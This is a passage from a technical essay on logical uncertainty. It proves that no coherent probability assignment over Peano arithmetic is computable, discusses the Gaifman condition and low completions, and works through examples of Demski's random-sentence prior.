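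Hutter and colleagues consider adding more names with an operator for "the object that …", which turns a description into a name. They leave it out of their logic because it would prevent universal hypotheses about the natural numbers from being confirmed by checking the numerals, even in the limit. If exactly one non-standard number lacked B, the phrase "the object that lacks B" would name it. That number would then belong to the list of instances, so checking 0, 1, 2, … would no longer cover the whole list.

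### Over arithmetic, only truth remains

For PA, the Gaifman condition excludes far more than the strange completion D. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment over PA that satisfies it must give probability 1 to every sentence true in the standard model and 0 to every false one. (As printed, their theorem multiplies the probabilities of two incompatible sentences where additivity requires a sum, but the proof uses the ordinary rule for negation.)

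Under this condition, the measure on completions puts all its probability on completions of PA that have fully named models. In such a model every element is the value of a numeral, so the model is a copy of the standard one and its completion is true arithmetic. The mixture with 0.9 on true arithmetic and 0.1 on D therefore violates the condition, as does any mixture that puts weight on a completion containing a false sentence.

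A direct proof by induction on quantifiers shows where the condition is needed. It starts with sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "some x below 100 has x × x = 49". PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones by finite calculation, so coherence alone gives them the right values. The published proof starts one level higher, with sentences that have an unbounded "some" in front. PA proves the true ones but cannot refute some of the false ones, such as "PA is inconsistent". Starting from bounded quantifiers avoids this difficulty.

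Now take a sentence "some x has F", and assume that all the instances F(0), F(1), F(2), … already have the right probabilities.

- If the sentence is true, then F(k) is true for some k and has probability 1. F(k) implies "some x has F", so that sentence also has probability 1.
- If the sentence is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of instances. By the Gaifman condition, the sentence has probability 0 as well.

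A sentence "all x have F" is equivalent to the negation of "some x lacks F", so its value follows from the rule for negation. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with its unbounded quantifiers in front, and equivalent sentences have the same probability, so the induction covers every sentence. It uses the Gaifman condition only for false "some" sentences, but the step for each new quantifier depends on the values already found for sentences with fewer quantifiers.

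For the twin prime conjecture, the proof would have two cases. If the conjecture is true, then for each number n there is a pair of twin primes above n, and a calculation verifies it, so "there is a pair above n" has probability 1. Any finite conjunction of these claims also has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the whole conjecture probability 1. If the conjecture is false, some n has no twin primes above it. Each candidate pair above that n fails, so the Gaifman condition gives "there is a pair above n" probability 0. The conjecture implies this claim, so it must have probability 0 too. An intermediate value such as 0.9 is therefore impossible, whether or not anyone ever finds a proof.

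By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment P. Defining P here means defining, for each sentence φ and each error bound, a rational approximation to P(φ) within that bound. If a formula did this, then the formula "the approximation to P(φ) within 1/4 is greater than 1/2" would hold of exactly the codes of the true sentences, which the theorem rules out. Arithmetic can define every limit-computable function, so P is not even limit computable.

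Confirmation also has no benefit for sentences of pure arithmetic, because each true universal sentence has probability 1 before anyone checks an instance. A coherent assignment over PA cannot give up the Gaifman condition and still confirm every true sentence of the form "all x have F", including those where F has its own quantifiers. By the argument of Hutter and colleagues, which also applies here, such an assignment would satisfy the Gaifman condition and so equal truth. A limit-computable assignment must therefore fail to confirm some of these sentences.

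### Measuring only the empirical part

Gaifman and Snir knew in 1982 that no arithmetical formula could define their probabilities on all sentences. They were mainly interested in learning from experience, and treated mathematics as a fixed background. Their language adds empirical symbols to arithmetic, such as a predicate B, where B(n) means that toss number n comes up heads. Their worlds all have the natural numbers as their domain and differ only in the interpretation of the empirical symbols.

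Gaifman and Snir therefore judged the complexity of an assignment by its values on elementary empirical sentences, which combine finitely many basic statements, such as B(3) and B(7), using "and", "or" and "not". Since these values determine all the others, they call an assignment definable if an arithmetical formula defines it on the elementary sentences. For independent tosses of a coin with probability p of heads, a particular sequence of k heads and m tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. If p is a computable number, the assignment counts as computable, even though it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

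The values still become harder to compute as sentences gain quantifiers, and Gaifman and Snir work out by how much. If an assignment is computable on elementary sentences, it is limit computable on sentences with one block of unbounded quantifiers of the same kind, and each further alternation between "all" and "some" can raise the complexity by one more level. This limits what can be computed, but it still gives information about the more complex sentences, such as "infinitely many tosses come up heads".

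Even by this generous measure, a definable assignment cannot satisfy the Cournot condition. Gaifman and Snir construct a Π2 sentence σ which states that B holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. σ lists the rules for truth. For example, B must hold of the code of "not A" exactly when it does not hold of the code of A, and of the code of "all x have F" exactly when it holds of the codes of all the instances. One choice of B satisfies these rules, so σ is true in a fully named model. But if a definable assignment gave σ positive probability, then "σ, and B holds of the code of φ" would have positive probability exactly when φ is true. This would define truth in arithmetic, which is impossible, so every definable assignment gives σ probability 0.

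Some forms of open-mindedness are less demanding. In a language whose only empirical symbols are predicates, Gaifman and Snir construct an assignment that is limit computable on elementary sentences and gives positive probability to every Π1 sentence that is true in at least one of their worlds. No assignment that is computable on elementary sentences can do this, by a version of Putnam's diagonal argument. More generally, making an assignment less dogmatic in this way requires making it more complex. For each level of definability, there is an assignment one level up that gives positive probability to every sentence to which at least one assignment of the lower level gives positive probability.

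Mercier and colleagues object that measuring definability on elementary empirical sentences defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. Apart from the numerals, these sentences contain no arithmetical symbols, so the definable part of the assignment covers little more than the simple languages Putnam wanted to leave behind. One could extend the definable part to arithmetical sentences with up to some fixed number of quantifier alternations, since arithmetic can define truth for these. But a computable assignment would then cover only the sentences with bounded quantifiers, a restriction that Mercier and colleagues reject as "draconian".

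Such priors have values on every sentence, not just the elementary ones, so the objection is overstated. The results on quantifiers bound how hard those values are to compute. Gaifman and Snir's approach seems reasonable for a scientist who wants to learn about coin tosses and is willing to treat mathematics as known. It doesn't help someone who is unsure about the twin prime conjecture, because the only probabilities it allows for the conjecture are 0 and 1.

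To allow arithmetical sentences to have probabilities between 0 and 1, we have to give up the Gaifman condition for arithmetic. We also have to define coherence by what PA proves, as Mercier and colleagues do, rather than by what is true in worlds that share the standard numbers. Every arithmetical truth holds in all of those worlds, so requiring probability 1 for whatever holds in all of them would again force every arithmetical sentence to have probability 0 or 1, even without the Gaifman condition.

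## Why no algorithm can compute a coherent assignment

Without the Gaifman condition, only the two coherence conditions remain. The tree of sentences shows that they are easy to satisfy in principle, but no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

To get a contradiction from the assumption that an algorithm computes a coherent assignment, we need a computation whose output depends on the algorithm's own estimate of that output. Mercier and colleagues instead remark in their conclusion that a function that gives 1 to all theorems must have some way to determine which sentences are theorems, which no algorithm can do. But the function that gives 1 to every sentence also gives 1 to all theorems, and it is trivial to compute. A coherent assignment can likewise give 1 to many sentences that PA does not prove, so we can't necessarily identify the theorems from its values. Garrabrant and colleagues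 come closer to a proof when they point out that a coherent assignment must be certain of the output of every computation that ends, but an algorithm could meet this demand for any single computation by running it.

### A sentence about its own estimate

Suppose an algorithm A computes a coherent assignment P over PA. A number x has property E if A's estimate for sentence number x, accurate to within 1/4, is below 1/2. A terminating computation decides whether a given number has E. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, cites the fact that PA has a formula for every property that can be decided this way, and that PA proves each true instance of the formula and refutes each false one. In effect, the proof or refutation checks the record of the computation line by line.

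The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "the code number of G has E". To construct G, let diag(n) be the code number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code number n and putting the numeral for n in place of its variable x. This is a routine operation on symbols, so PA can prove the value of diag(n) for each such n. Let D(x) be the formula "diag(x) has E", let d be the code number of D(x), and let G be the sentence D(d). By definition, diag(d) is the code number of G. PA proves this equation, so it also proves that G holds if and only if the code number of G has E, that is, if and only if A's estimate of P(G) is below 1/2.

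When we run A on G with the error bound 1/4, it returns some number q.

- If q is below 1/2, PA can verify this, so it proves G. Coherence then requires P(G) = 1, and an estimate within 1/4 of that is at least 3/4.
- If q is 1/2 or more, PA can verify this too, so it refutes G. Then P(G) = 0, and an estimate within 1/4 of that is at most 1/4.

Both cases contradict the assumption about q, so A cannot exist. For example, if A returned 0.3, G would be a theorem and so have probability 1, and if A returned 0.8, G would have probability 0.

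The same argument works with a program instead of the diagonal lemma. Let p be a program that contains a copy of A and uses a standard technique to reconstruct its own text. It runs A on the sentence "p prints 1", then prints 1 if the estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the sentence is true exactly when A gives it a probability below 1/2. Putnam's 1963 diagonal argument has the same structure, with the next observation in place of p's output.

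PA decides the sentence G, unlike Gödel's undecidable sentences, and the proof is little more than a record of A's computation. So A fails on a question that anyone could settle by running A and looking at its answer. Patching A to give the right value for G doesn't help, because the patched program is a different algorithm with its own sentence of this kind.

The proof uses only the requirement that theorems get probability 1 and refuted sentences get probability 0. It never adds two probabilities, and a weaker requirement would be enough. No algorithm can assign a number to each sentence so that every theorem gets at least 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes gets less than 1/2. The proof uses the same G, with these numbers in place of A's estimates.

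### Reading a completion off the probabilities

A second proof uses the tree of sentences, whose nodes are conjunctions. Suppose again that A computes a coherent P over PA. Then a program can start at the root and follow a branch on which every node has positive probability.

Say the program has reached a conjunction c with P(c) > 0 and the next sentence is φ. By the splitting rule, the probabilities of "c and φ" and "c and ¬φ" add up to P(c), so at least one of them is positive. The program runs A on both with error bounds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, until one estimate is larger than its error bound. That conjunction must have positive probability, so the program moves to it. The search always ends, because the more probable conjunction has probability at least P(c)/2, so its estimate will exceed the error bound once the bound is below P(c)/4.

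For instance, suppose c has probability 0.3 and PA together with c refutes φ, so that the children have probabilities 0 and 0.3. With an error bound of 1/8, the estimate for the first child is at most 0.125 and cannot pass. The estimate for the second is at least 0.175 and passes, so the program avoids a contradiction without examining any proofs.

The program takes whichever child passes first. The version that Mercier and colleagues print instead takes the least string that meets the condition, so it prefers one side of the tree. It would therefore have to find out when the preferred child has probability exactly 0, which no finite number of estimates can show. The slip is easy to repair and does not affect their result.

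Every node on the branch is consistent with PA, because coherence gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes. By compactness, so is the whole infinite list of choices. The list contains φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ, so it is a completion of PA, and the program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it by following the branch down to that sentence. But no completion of PA is computable. If one were, its sentences would be a computable set of axioms for a consistent and complete theory containing PA, which the incompleteness theorem of Gödel and Rosser rules out. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π^0_1 Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, list the noncomputability of these completions as an immediate corollary of the theorem.

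No algorithm can approximate a coherent assignment from one side either, because the rule P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ) makes every semicomputable coherent assignment computable. For example, if an algorithm's rising lower bounds have reached 0.62 for φ and 0.35 for ¬φ, P(φ) must lie between 0.62 and 0.65.

Mercier and colleagues reach this result by applying the extraction directly to a semicomputable assignment and stating that the resulting completion is also semicomputable. As printed, this step is not justified, because a program that consults a semicomputable function can produce something that is not semicomputable. Knowing that the approximation is two-sided fixes the problem, because P is then computable and so is the completion.

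### Which theories the theorem covers

The diagonal proof needs only a theory that can verify calculations, so it does not use the axioms of induction. Robinson arithmetic, which Raphael Robinson introduced in 1950, is enough. It has the same language as PA but only seven axioms. Four are the rules for adding and multiplying by 0 and by a successor. The other three state that 0 is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that every number except 0 is a successor. A coherent assignment over a stronger theory is also coherent over Robinson arithmetic, because the theorems of the weaker theory are theorems of the stronger one. So no consistent theory that contains these seven axioms has a computable coherent assignment.

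With no axioms at all, however, a computable coherent assignment exists. Consider the structure whose only element is 0, with S0 = 0, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 × 0 = 0. Every equation is true in it, so we can check whether a sentence holds by deleting the quantifiers, replacing each equation with "true", and evaluating the result with truth tables. Giving 1 to the sentences that hold and 0 to the others is coherent over bare logic, since theorems of logic hold in every structure and incompatible sentences never hold together. This assignment gives 1 to every theorem of logic, even though no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems.

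Another computable assignment gives positive probability to more sentences. For each n, there are finitely many ways to interpret 0, S, + and × on a set of n elements (2,048 ways for n = 2). We give the structures of size n a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, divided equally among them. To approximate the probability of a sentence, we check all structures with at most k elements, which leaves an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Every sentence that holds in some finite structure has positive probability. The conjunction of the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic holds in no finite structure, and so has probability 0, because the axioms require 0, S0, SS0 and so on to be all different.

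Adding infinite structures cannot improve matters. Let ρ be the conjunction of the seven axioms, and suppose a computable assignment P, coherent over bare logic, gives ρ a positive probability. Define a new assignment by conditioning on ρ:

P(φ | ρ) = P(φ and ρ) / P(ρ).

An algorithm can compute this ratio, because the denominator is a fixed positive number that it can approximate to any precision. If Robinson arithmetic proves φ, then ρ implies φ, so the numerator equals the denominator and φ has conditional probability 1. The ratio is also additive, because P is. The new assignment is therefore computable and coherent over Robinson arithmetic, which is impossible, so P(ρ) must be 0. A computable reasoner who is coherent about logic alone must therefore be certain that at least one of seven elementary statements about addition and multiplication is false. I find this more disturbing than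 the theorem about PA, because the reasoner has not assumed any arithmetic.

This limit does not apply to decidable theories. Presburger's theory of addition is decidable and complete, so its only coherent assignment gives 1 to the theorems and 0 to everything else, and an algorithm can compute it. If a theory is decidable but incomplete, a program can run the tree procedure unchanged, because it can check which nodes the theory refutes. If the procedure splits the probability equally wherever the tree branches, the resulting assignment is computable, coherent and non-dogmatic. Logic with only names and one-place predicates is also decidable, even with quantifiers, which helps explain why the problem does not arise for languages like Carnap's.

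A consistent theory has a computable coherent assignment if and only if it has a computable completion. If a coherent assignment P is computable, the extraction procedure computes a completion from it. If a completion is computable, assigning 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences is coherent and computable. Logicians call a theory essentially undecidable when no consistent extension of it is decidable, and these are the theories for which every coherent assignment is uncomputable. Bare logic is undecidable but not essentially undecidable, so it has a computable coherent assignment.

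Philosophers disagree about whether such a result undermines coherence as a standard for belief. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proposes to model believers as Turing machines with unlimited time and memory, so that the results apply to anyone with no more computing power than that. He argues that if no such machine can satisfy a supposed norm, real reasoners have no obligation to satisfy it, though this does not mean that they ought to violate it. He expects the restriction to computable probabilities to matter little, since most of the probabilities that statisticians use in practice are computable. That may be right for statistics, but over PA the restriction rules out every coherent assignment. Jennifer Carr, whose view he discusses, defends norms for idealised believers and denies that "ought" implies "can" for them. On her view, coherence remains an ideal despite the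 theorem.

### How much extra information is enough

Computability theory measures the difficulty of an uncomputable problem by the information that would solve it. An oracle is an infinite list of yes-or-no answers that a program can look up while it runs. A standard example is the halting problem, which lists whether each program eventually halts. An oracle computes a function if some program with access to the oracle computes that function.

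The extraction procedure still works when A has an oracle, and so does the reverse step from a completion to an assignment. An oracle therefore computes some coherent assignment over PA if and only if it computes some completion of PA. Diamondstone and colleagues give several other descriptions of these oracles, which they credit to Dana Scott, to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, and to Robert Solovay. One is that whenever a program can draw an infinite tree with at most two branches at each node, a program with the oracle can find an infinite path through it.

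Even rough estimates require an oracle of this kind. Suppose an oracle computes a function f that is at least 1/2 on all theorems of PA and below 1/2 on all sentences PA refutes, with no further restrictions. Part of the proof in the survey shows how a program can use f to build a completion of PA. When the program has accepted a finite list F of sentences consistent with PA and reaches the next sentence ψ, it looks up the value of f for the sentence "a search through proofs finds a contradiction from PA, F and ψ before it finds one from PA, F and ¬ψ".

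If ψ conflicts with what the program has accepted, the search finds that contradiction first. PA can verify this, so the sentence about the search has a value of at least 1/2, and the program accepts ¬ψ. If ¬ψ conflicts, PA refutes the sentence about the search, its value is below 1/2, and the program accepts ψ. If neither conflicts, the program can safely accept either. Requiring additivity therefore makes the problem no harder, since any algorithm that could separate theorems from refuted sentences at 1/2 could be used to compute a coherent assignment.

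The completions of PA are the infinite paths through a tree that a program can compute. No program can decide in general whether PA refutes a node, so we remove a node at level n only if a search of n steps finds a refutation of it. Some contradictions take longer to find, so the remaining tree has dead ends, but every infinite path is a completion. A completion is hard to compute because a program cannot always tell which branch at a fork leads to a dead end.

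### A completion computable in the limit

A program with the halting problem as an oracle can recognise the dead ends, because it can use the oracle to check whether a search for a refutation of a given node halts. It can therefore compute a completion. By a standard theorem, the functions computable with this oracle are exactly the limit-computable ones. Mercier and colleagues obtain their limit-computable assignment in this way, from Adolf Lindenbaum's method of accepting each sentence in turn unless it conflicts with the earlier choices. They rely on Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that a completion of PA constructed by this method can be defined in the language of arithmetic.

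An ordinary computer can approximate the construction by accepting every sentence provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a contradiction. If accepting a sentence counts as going left and rejecting it as going right, the current branch is always the leftmost one without a known refutation, and each revision moves it further right. There are 2ⁿ branches of length n, so the decision on the n-th sentence can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,023 times for the tenth sentence. Nobody can calculate when the last change will occur, so knowing the maximum number of changes does not bound the remaining error.

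The verdicts depend on the order of the list. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, the computer accepts this false sentence and never reverses that verdict, because PA cannot refute it.

Because conditioning has no effect on an assignment of zeros and ones, Mercier and colleagues also mix several such assignments. They add empirical predicates to the language, begin the construction from different finite lists of observations, and give the resulting completions rational weights. For example, one completion might start from "toss 1 came up heads" and another from "toss 1 came up tails", with weight 1/2 each. Conditional probabilities in the mixture are also limit computable, as ratios of limit-computable numbers, provided the condition has positive probability. However, the mixture allows only limited learning, because any evidence that changes the probabilities must eliminate at least one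 completion. With ten completions, the probabilities can change at most nine times before they are all 0 or 1.

The diagonal argument does not rule out limit-computable coherent assignments, but it limits their accuracy. For a limit-computable P, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G* that PA proves equivalent to "the estimates of P(G*) converge to a number below 1/2". A finite calculation may not settle whether they do, so PA may leave G* undecided, and coherence then allows P(G*) to lie strictly between 0 and 1. But G* is true exactly when P(G*) is below 1/2. Every limit-computable coherent assignment over PA therefore gives some true sentence a probability below 1/2 or some false sentence a probability of at least 1/2.

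### Completions weaker than the halting problem

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit computability "is the best we can do". This is correct if the choice is among computable, semicomputable and limit computable, but limit-computable functions differ greatly in how much information they contain. Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that some completions of PA are low. A set is low if a program with an oracle for the halting problem can decide which programs halt when given that set as their oracle.

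Their proof, as Diamondstone and colleagues present it, starts with the computable tree for PA and thins it out in steps, one for each oracle program. Each step considers the nodes at which the program has not yet halted, using the branch up to that node as its oracle. If these nodes form an infinite tree, the proof keeps only them, and the program does not halt on any remaining path. If they form a finite tree, the proof keeps the old tree, and the program halts on every path in it. The halting problem is enough to determine which case applies, because a tree of this kind is finite exactly when a search for an empty level halts. By compactness, at least one path survives all the steps. The halting problem is then enough to determine whether each oracle program halts with that path as its oracle, so the path is low.

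A low set cannot compute the halting problem. If it could, the halting problem would determine which programs halt when they use the halting problem as their oracle, and Turing's diagonal argument rules this out. A low completion therefore gives a coherent assignment that is uncomputable but strictly weaker than the halting problem. No algorithm could use its values to decide which sentences are theorems of PA. A program halts if and only if PA proves that it does, so deciding which sentences are theorems would solve the halting problem. The remark about theoremhood in the conclusion of Mercier and colleagues is therefore false as a general claim, although the theorem it is meant to explain is true.

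Jockusch and Soare also proved that for every uncomputable set X, some completion of PA does not compute X, so the completions have no uncomputable information in common. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) calls this surprising and warns against concluding that completions contain no uncomputable information. Each completion does contain some, because it is itself uncomputable.

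The computing power of completions has no upper limit either. At every second step of building a completion, one can take a sentence that the theory so far leaves undecided and accept or reject it according to the next entry in any infinite yes-or-no list. Gödel's proof provides a mechanical way to find the undecided sentence, so a program with access to the finished completion can recover the list. Diamondstone and colleagues use this construction to show that whenever an oracle computes some completion of PA, another completion has exactly the same computing power as the oracle.

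Coin tosses do not supply the missing information, because an infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero of computing a completion of PA. Suppose the probability were positive. Since there are only countably many programs, some single program would succeed with positive probability. By a standard result of measure theory, there would then be a finite run of initial tosses after which this program succeeds on more than 3/4 of the continuations. Each of these continuations gives a completion, which contains every theorem of PA and no sentence that PA refutes.

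An ordinary program could take any sentence, simulate more and more of these continuations, and stop when more than a quarter of them agree on an answer. It would always stop, because more than 3/4 of them give one of only two answers, so at least one answer must come from more than a quarter. If the sentence is a theorem or is refuted, fewer than a quarter can give the wrong answer. The program would therefore separate the theorems from the refuted sentences, which the diagonal argument shows no program can do. So with probability 1, random tosses compute no completion of PA and no coherent assignment over it. This applies to any method that draws sentences at random, such as Demski's random-sentence prior, if it is supposed to finish each answer in finite time.

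In the other direction, every completion of PA computes some random sequence, where "random" means that the sequence passes every test for regularity from a certain computable family. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) strengthens this. Suppose an oracle z computes a completion of PA and also computes a random sequence x that does not compute z. Then z computes a second random sequence y such that x and y together compute exactly what z computes. Two random sequences can therefore compute a completion together, even though almost no single sequence computes one.

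### What non-dogmatism costs

The weak assignments from low completions take only the values 0 and 1, and they give probability 0 to many sentences that are consistent with PA. A non-dogmatic assignment computes the halting problem, so it cannot be that weak.

To see this, let P be coherent and non-dogmatic over PA, and take any program p. Let φ be the sentence "p never halts". If p halts, PA proves that it does, so P(φ) = 0. If p never halts, then φ is true, and it is consistent with PA as long as PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. Non-dogmatism then requires P(φ) > 0. Someone with access to P can therefore decide whether p halts by running p while calculating closer and closer estimates of P(φ). Eventually, either p halts or an estimate exceeds its error bound, which shows that P(φ) > 0 and so p never halts.

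The proof uses non-dogmatism only for sentences of the form "p never halts", which are all Π1. So a coherent assignment already solves the halting problem if it gives each Π1 statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, positive probability unless PA refutes it. The same argument applies over bare logic if we use the sentence "ρ, and p never halts", where ρ is again the conjunction of Robinson's axioms. Therefore, even with no axioms, no computable assignment is both coherent and non-dogmatic, although some computable assignments are coherent.

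An oracle for the halting problem is also enough to compute such an assignment, because it lets a program recognise the nodes that PA refutes and so build the tree with equal halves. The resulting assignment is coherent, non-dogmatic and limit computable, and the probability of the n-th sentence is an integer multiple of 2⁻ⁿ. Its main weakness is that it depends on the order of the sentences, a problem unrelated to computability.

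## Building a coherent prior by drawing random sentences

The tree with equal halves depends on the order in which the sentences are listed. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) instead draws the sentences in random order, and whether a claim or its negation comes up first is also random. The resulting prior is coherent and non-dogmatic, and it depends on how likely each sentence is to be drawn rather than on a fixed list.

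### The procedure

Take a theory T, such as PA, and give every sentence φ of its language a positive weight w(φ), so that all the weights add up to 1. A weight is a chance of being drawn and says nothing yet about truth, so φ and a long-winded equivalent of φ can have very different weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
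3. Keep it if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue for ever.

P(φ) is the chance that the process keeps φ at some point. No algorithm can carry out step 3 reliably, so for now we imagine an oracle that recognises consistent sets of sentences.

If we write sentences as strings of bits, a sentence of length n usually gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so if all of them were sentences, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. A code in which no sentence is the beginning of another keeps the total at most 1.

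Demski uses a random grammar, which builds a sentence piece by piece, writing "not", "and", a quantifier or an equation at random at each point. His language has infinitely many numbered predicate and function symbols. To write a number, the grammar repeatedly adds one of the ten digits or stops, each with probability 1/11, so symbol 7 has probability 1/121 and symbol 123 has probability 1/14,641. For the weights to add up to 1, the grammar must finish with probability 1. This happens only if it writes "and" or "or", which each require two more sentences, no more often than it writes a formula that requires none.

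### Why the result is coherent

With probability 1, the kept sentences form a completion of T. Take any sentence φ. The chance that φ fails to come up in n draws is (1 − w(φ))ⁿ, which tends to 0, so φ comes up with probability 1. When it does, the process keeps φ if it is consistent with T and the sentences already kept. Otherwise, T and those sentences together prove ¬φ. The process never keeps a sentence that creates a contradiction, so ¬φ stays consistent with the growing collection, and the process keeps ¬φ when it comes up. So with probability 1 the process eventually keeps either φ or ¬φ. Since there are only countably many sentences, with probability 1 this holds for all of them. Every finite part of the collection is consistent with T, so by compactness the whole collection is too.

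Coherence follows because P(φ) is now the chance that a random completion contains φ, and every probability measure on completions gives a coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in the same way for a later variant, which draws programs that print lists of sentences. Demski checks a slightly different set of rules directly, including P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). (The last line of his proof has "or" where it should have "and".)

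The process also gives every consistent sentence a positive minimum probability. If φ is consistent with T, the first draw is φ with probability w(φ), and the process then keeps it, so P(φ) is at least w(φ). The same holds for a first draw of any consistent sentence that implies φ, so P(φ) is at least the total weight of all such sentences. The prior is therefore non-dogmatic, and like every non-dogmatic coherent prior over PA, it can be used to compute the halting problem.

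Each completion of PA has probability 0 under these weights. Suppose that adding "not" to a sentence halves its weight, and let C be any completion. At each stage, infinitely many sentences are still undecided. For every undecided φ in C, the sentence ¬φ is also undecided, lies outside C and has half the weight of φ. The next undecided sentence drawn therefore belongs to C with probability at most 2/3. The chance that the first twenty such sentences all belong to C is at most about 0.0003, and this chance tends to 0 as more are drawn.

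### A case with four sentences

In a small example, the only axiom is "not both A and B", and the process draws only A, ¬A, B and ¬B, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The three possible outcomes are that only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true.

If A comes up first, the axiom rules out B, so the process eventually keeps ¬B. If ¬A comes up first, B and ¬B are both still possible and have equal weights, so the process keeps each with probability 1/2. If B comes up first, the process must eventually keep ¬A. If ¬B comes up first, A has twice the weight of ¬A, so the process keeps A with probability 2/3.

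| First draw | Chance | A alone | B alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| ¬B | 1/8 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Total | 1 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

So P(A) = 7/12, P(B) = 1/4, and the probability that both are false is 1/6.

We can get the same numbers by imagining two independent coin flips. One decides whether A or ¬A is drawn first, and gives A with probability 2/3. The other decides whether B or ¬B is drawn first, and gives B with probability 1/2. "Neither" occurs when both flips come up negative, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Both come up positive with probability 1/3, and the axiom then lets us keep only the sentence drawn first. A or ¬A is drawn before B or ¬B three times out of four, so we keep A in three quarters of these cases.

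Without the axiom, A would have had probability 2/3 and B would have had 1/2. The axiom lowers A's probability by 1/12 and B's by 1/4, so most of the adjustment falls on B, which tends to come up later. Hahn (2013) found in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop note, that this effect can become extreme when a very large number of sentences share a constraint.

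Starting from an axiom is also different from conditioning on it. If we run the two coins without the axiom and then condition on "not both", we discard the cases in which both come up positive, which are a third of the total. The remaining probabilities are 1/2 for A alone, 1/4 for B alone and 1/4 for neither. Starting from the axiom keeps those cases and assigns each one to whichever sentence came first, which is why A has 7/12. Both results are coherent, so we can't use coherence to choose between them.

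Demski's own process starts with no axioms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* mentions that the variant that draws programs can start from chosen axioms instead. This option matters for PA because no finite set of sentences consistent with PA implies all the induction axioms. A process that starts from bare logic could therefore draw the negation of some induction axiom at any stage. The probability that no induction axiom is ever ruled out may well be 0, in which case one can't condition on all of them being true. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main advance of the program variant was that it can give positive probability to some infinite lists of sentences, because a single program can print the whole list.

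The difference between axioms and conditions also affects predictions. *Modified Demski Prior Problem* considers the program variant when it is given the tosses of a biased coin. If the tosses are added as axioms, programs that make frequent guesses soon contradict one and are eliminated, even if they guess with the right frequency. Programs that rarely guess survive, and their uninformed guesses dominate the predictions. Conditioning on the tosses avoids this problem.

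### Choosing the language and the weights

Changing the weights in the four-sentence case changes the answers, sometimes by a lot.

| Weights of A, ¬A, B, ¬B | A alone | B alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 7/24 | 3/8 | 1/3 |

The middle row averages two trees with equal halves, one beginning with A and the other with B. So in this case, random drawing with equal weights averages over the order, as one would hope.

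The last row only exchanges the weights of A and ¬A, which a change of notation could also do. If the language had a basic symbol C for "A is false", then A would become "not C", and under a length weighting the longer expression would get the smaller weight. The probability of A would drop from 7/12 to 7/24, although the facts would be the same. Something similar can happen to "PA is consistent", which contains a "not" if we write it as "there is no proof of a contradiction". One remedy is to ignore an initial "not" when measuring length, so that a sentence and its negation have equal weights. Hahn uses such a measure in an example, and there each of a series of unrelated basic sentences gets probability 1/2.

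Adding vocabulary also changes the probabilities. In the middle row, the probability that neither A nor B is true is 1/4. If we add a sentence N, which means that neither is true, along with its negation, and give all six sentences weight 1/6, the three outcomes become symmetrical and each has probability 1/3. We could already express the meaning of N with A and B, but being able to draw it in one step makes it more probable.

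Suitable weights can produce any three positive probabilities that add up to 1. Let u be the chance that A comes up before ¬A, and v the chance that B comes up before ¬B. "Neither" then has probability (1 − u)(1 − v), and A alone can have any probability between u(1 − v) and u, depending on how often A or ¬A comes up before either B or ¬B. To match three target values, we can choose u slightly larger than the target for A, choose v to fit "neither", and then adjust how often A or ¬A comes up first. In this example, the procedure guarantees that the probabilities are coherent, and the weights determine their values.

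Weighting sentences by length reflects the defensible view that simple theories deserve more probability than complicated ones, but length depends on the language. Universal priors over sequences of symbols have a milder form of this weakness. Two of them can differ by at most a constant factor, because a single program translates the inputs of one into those of the other. This argument does not apply to the random-sentence process, which uses its weights at every draw, so a change of language can affect the result repeatedly.

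### Weighted lists of models

Hutter and colleagues used a more direct construction in their existence proof, a weighted list of models. To apply it over T, we list the sentences consistent with T and choose for each one a model of T in which it is true. The result is coherent, and it is non-dogmatic because the i-th sentence on the list has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

The construction requires knowing which sentences are consistent and picking a completion for each. For PA, an oracle for the halting problem is enough for both. The weights after the k-th add up to exactly 1/(k + 1), so a program with this oracle can also calculate how far its answer might be off.

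The list is an odd description of someone's beliefs. It gives half the probability to the model chosen for the first sentence, so anyone who holds this prior is at least 50 per cent sure that the model's answers to all questions of arithmetic are correct, including questions that have nothing to do with the first sentence. The random-sentence prior avoids this because it gives no single completion of PA positive probability.

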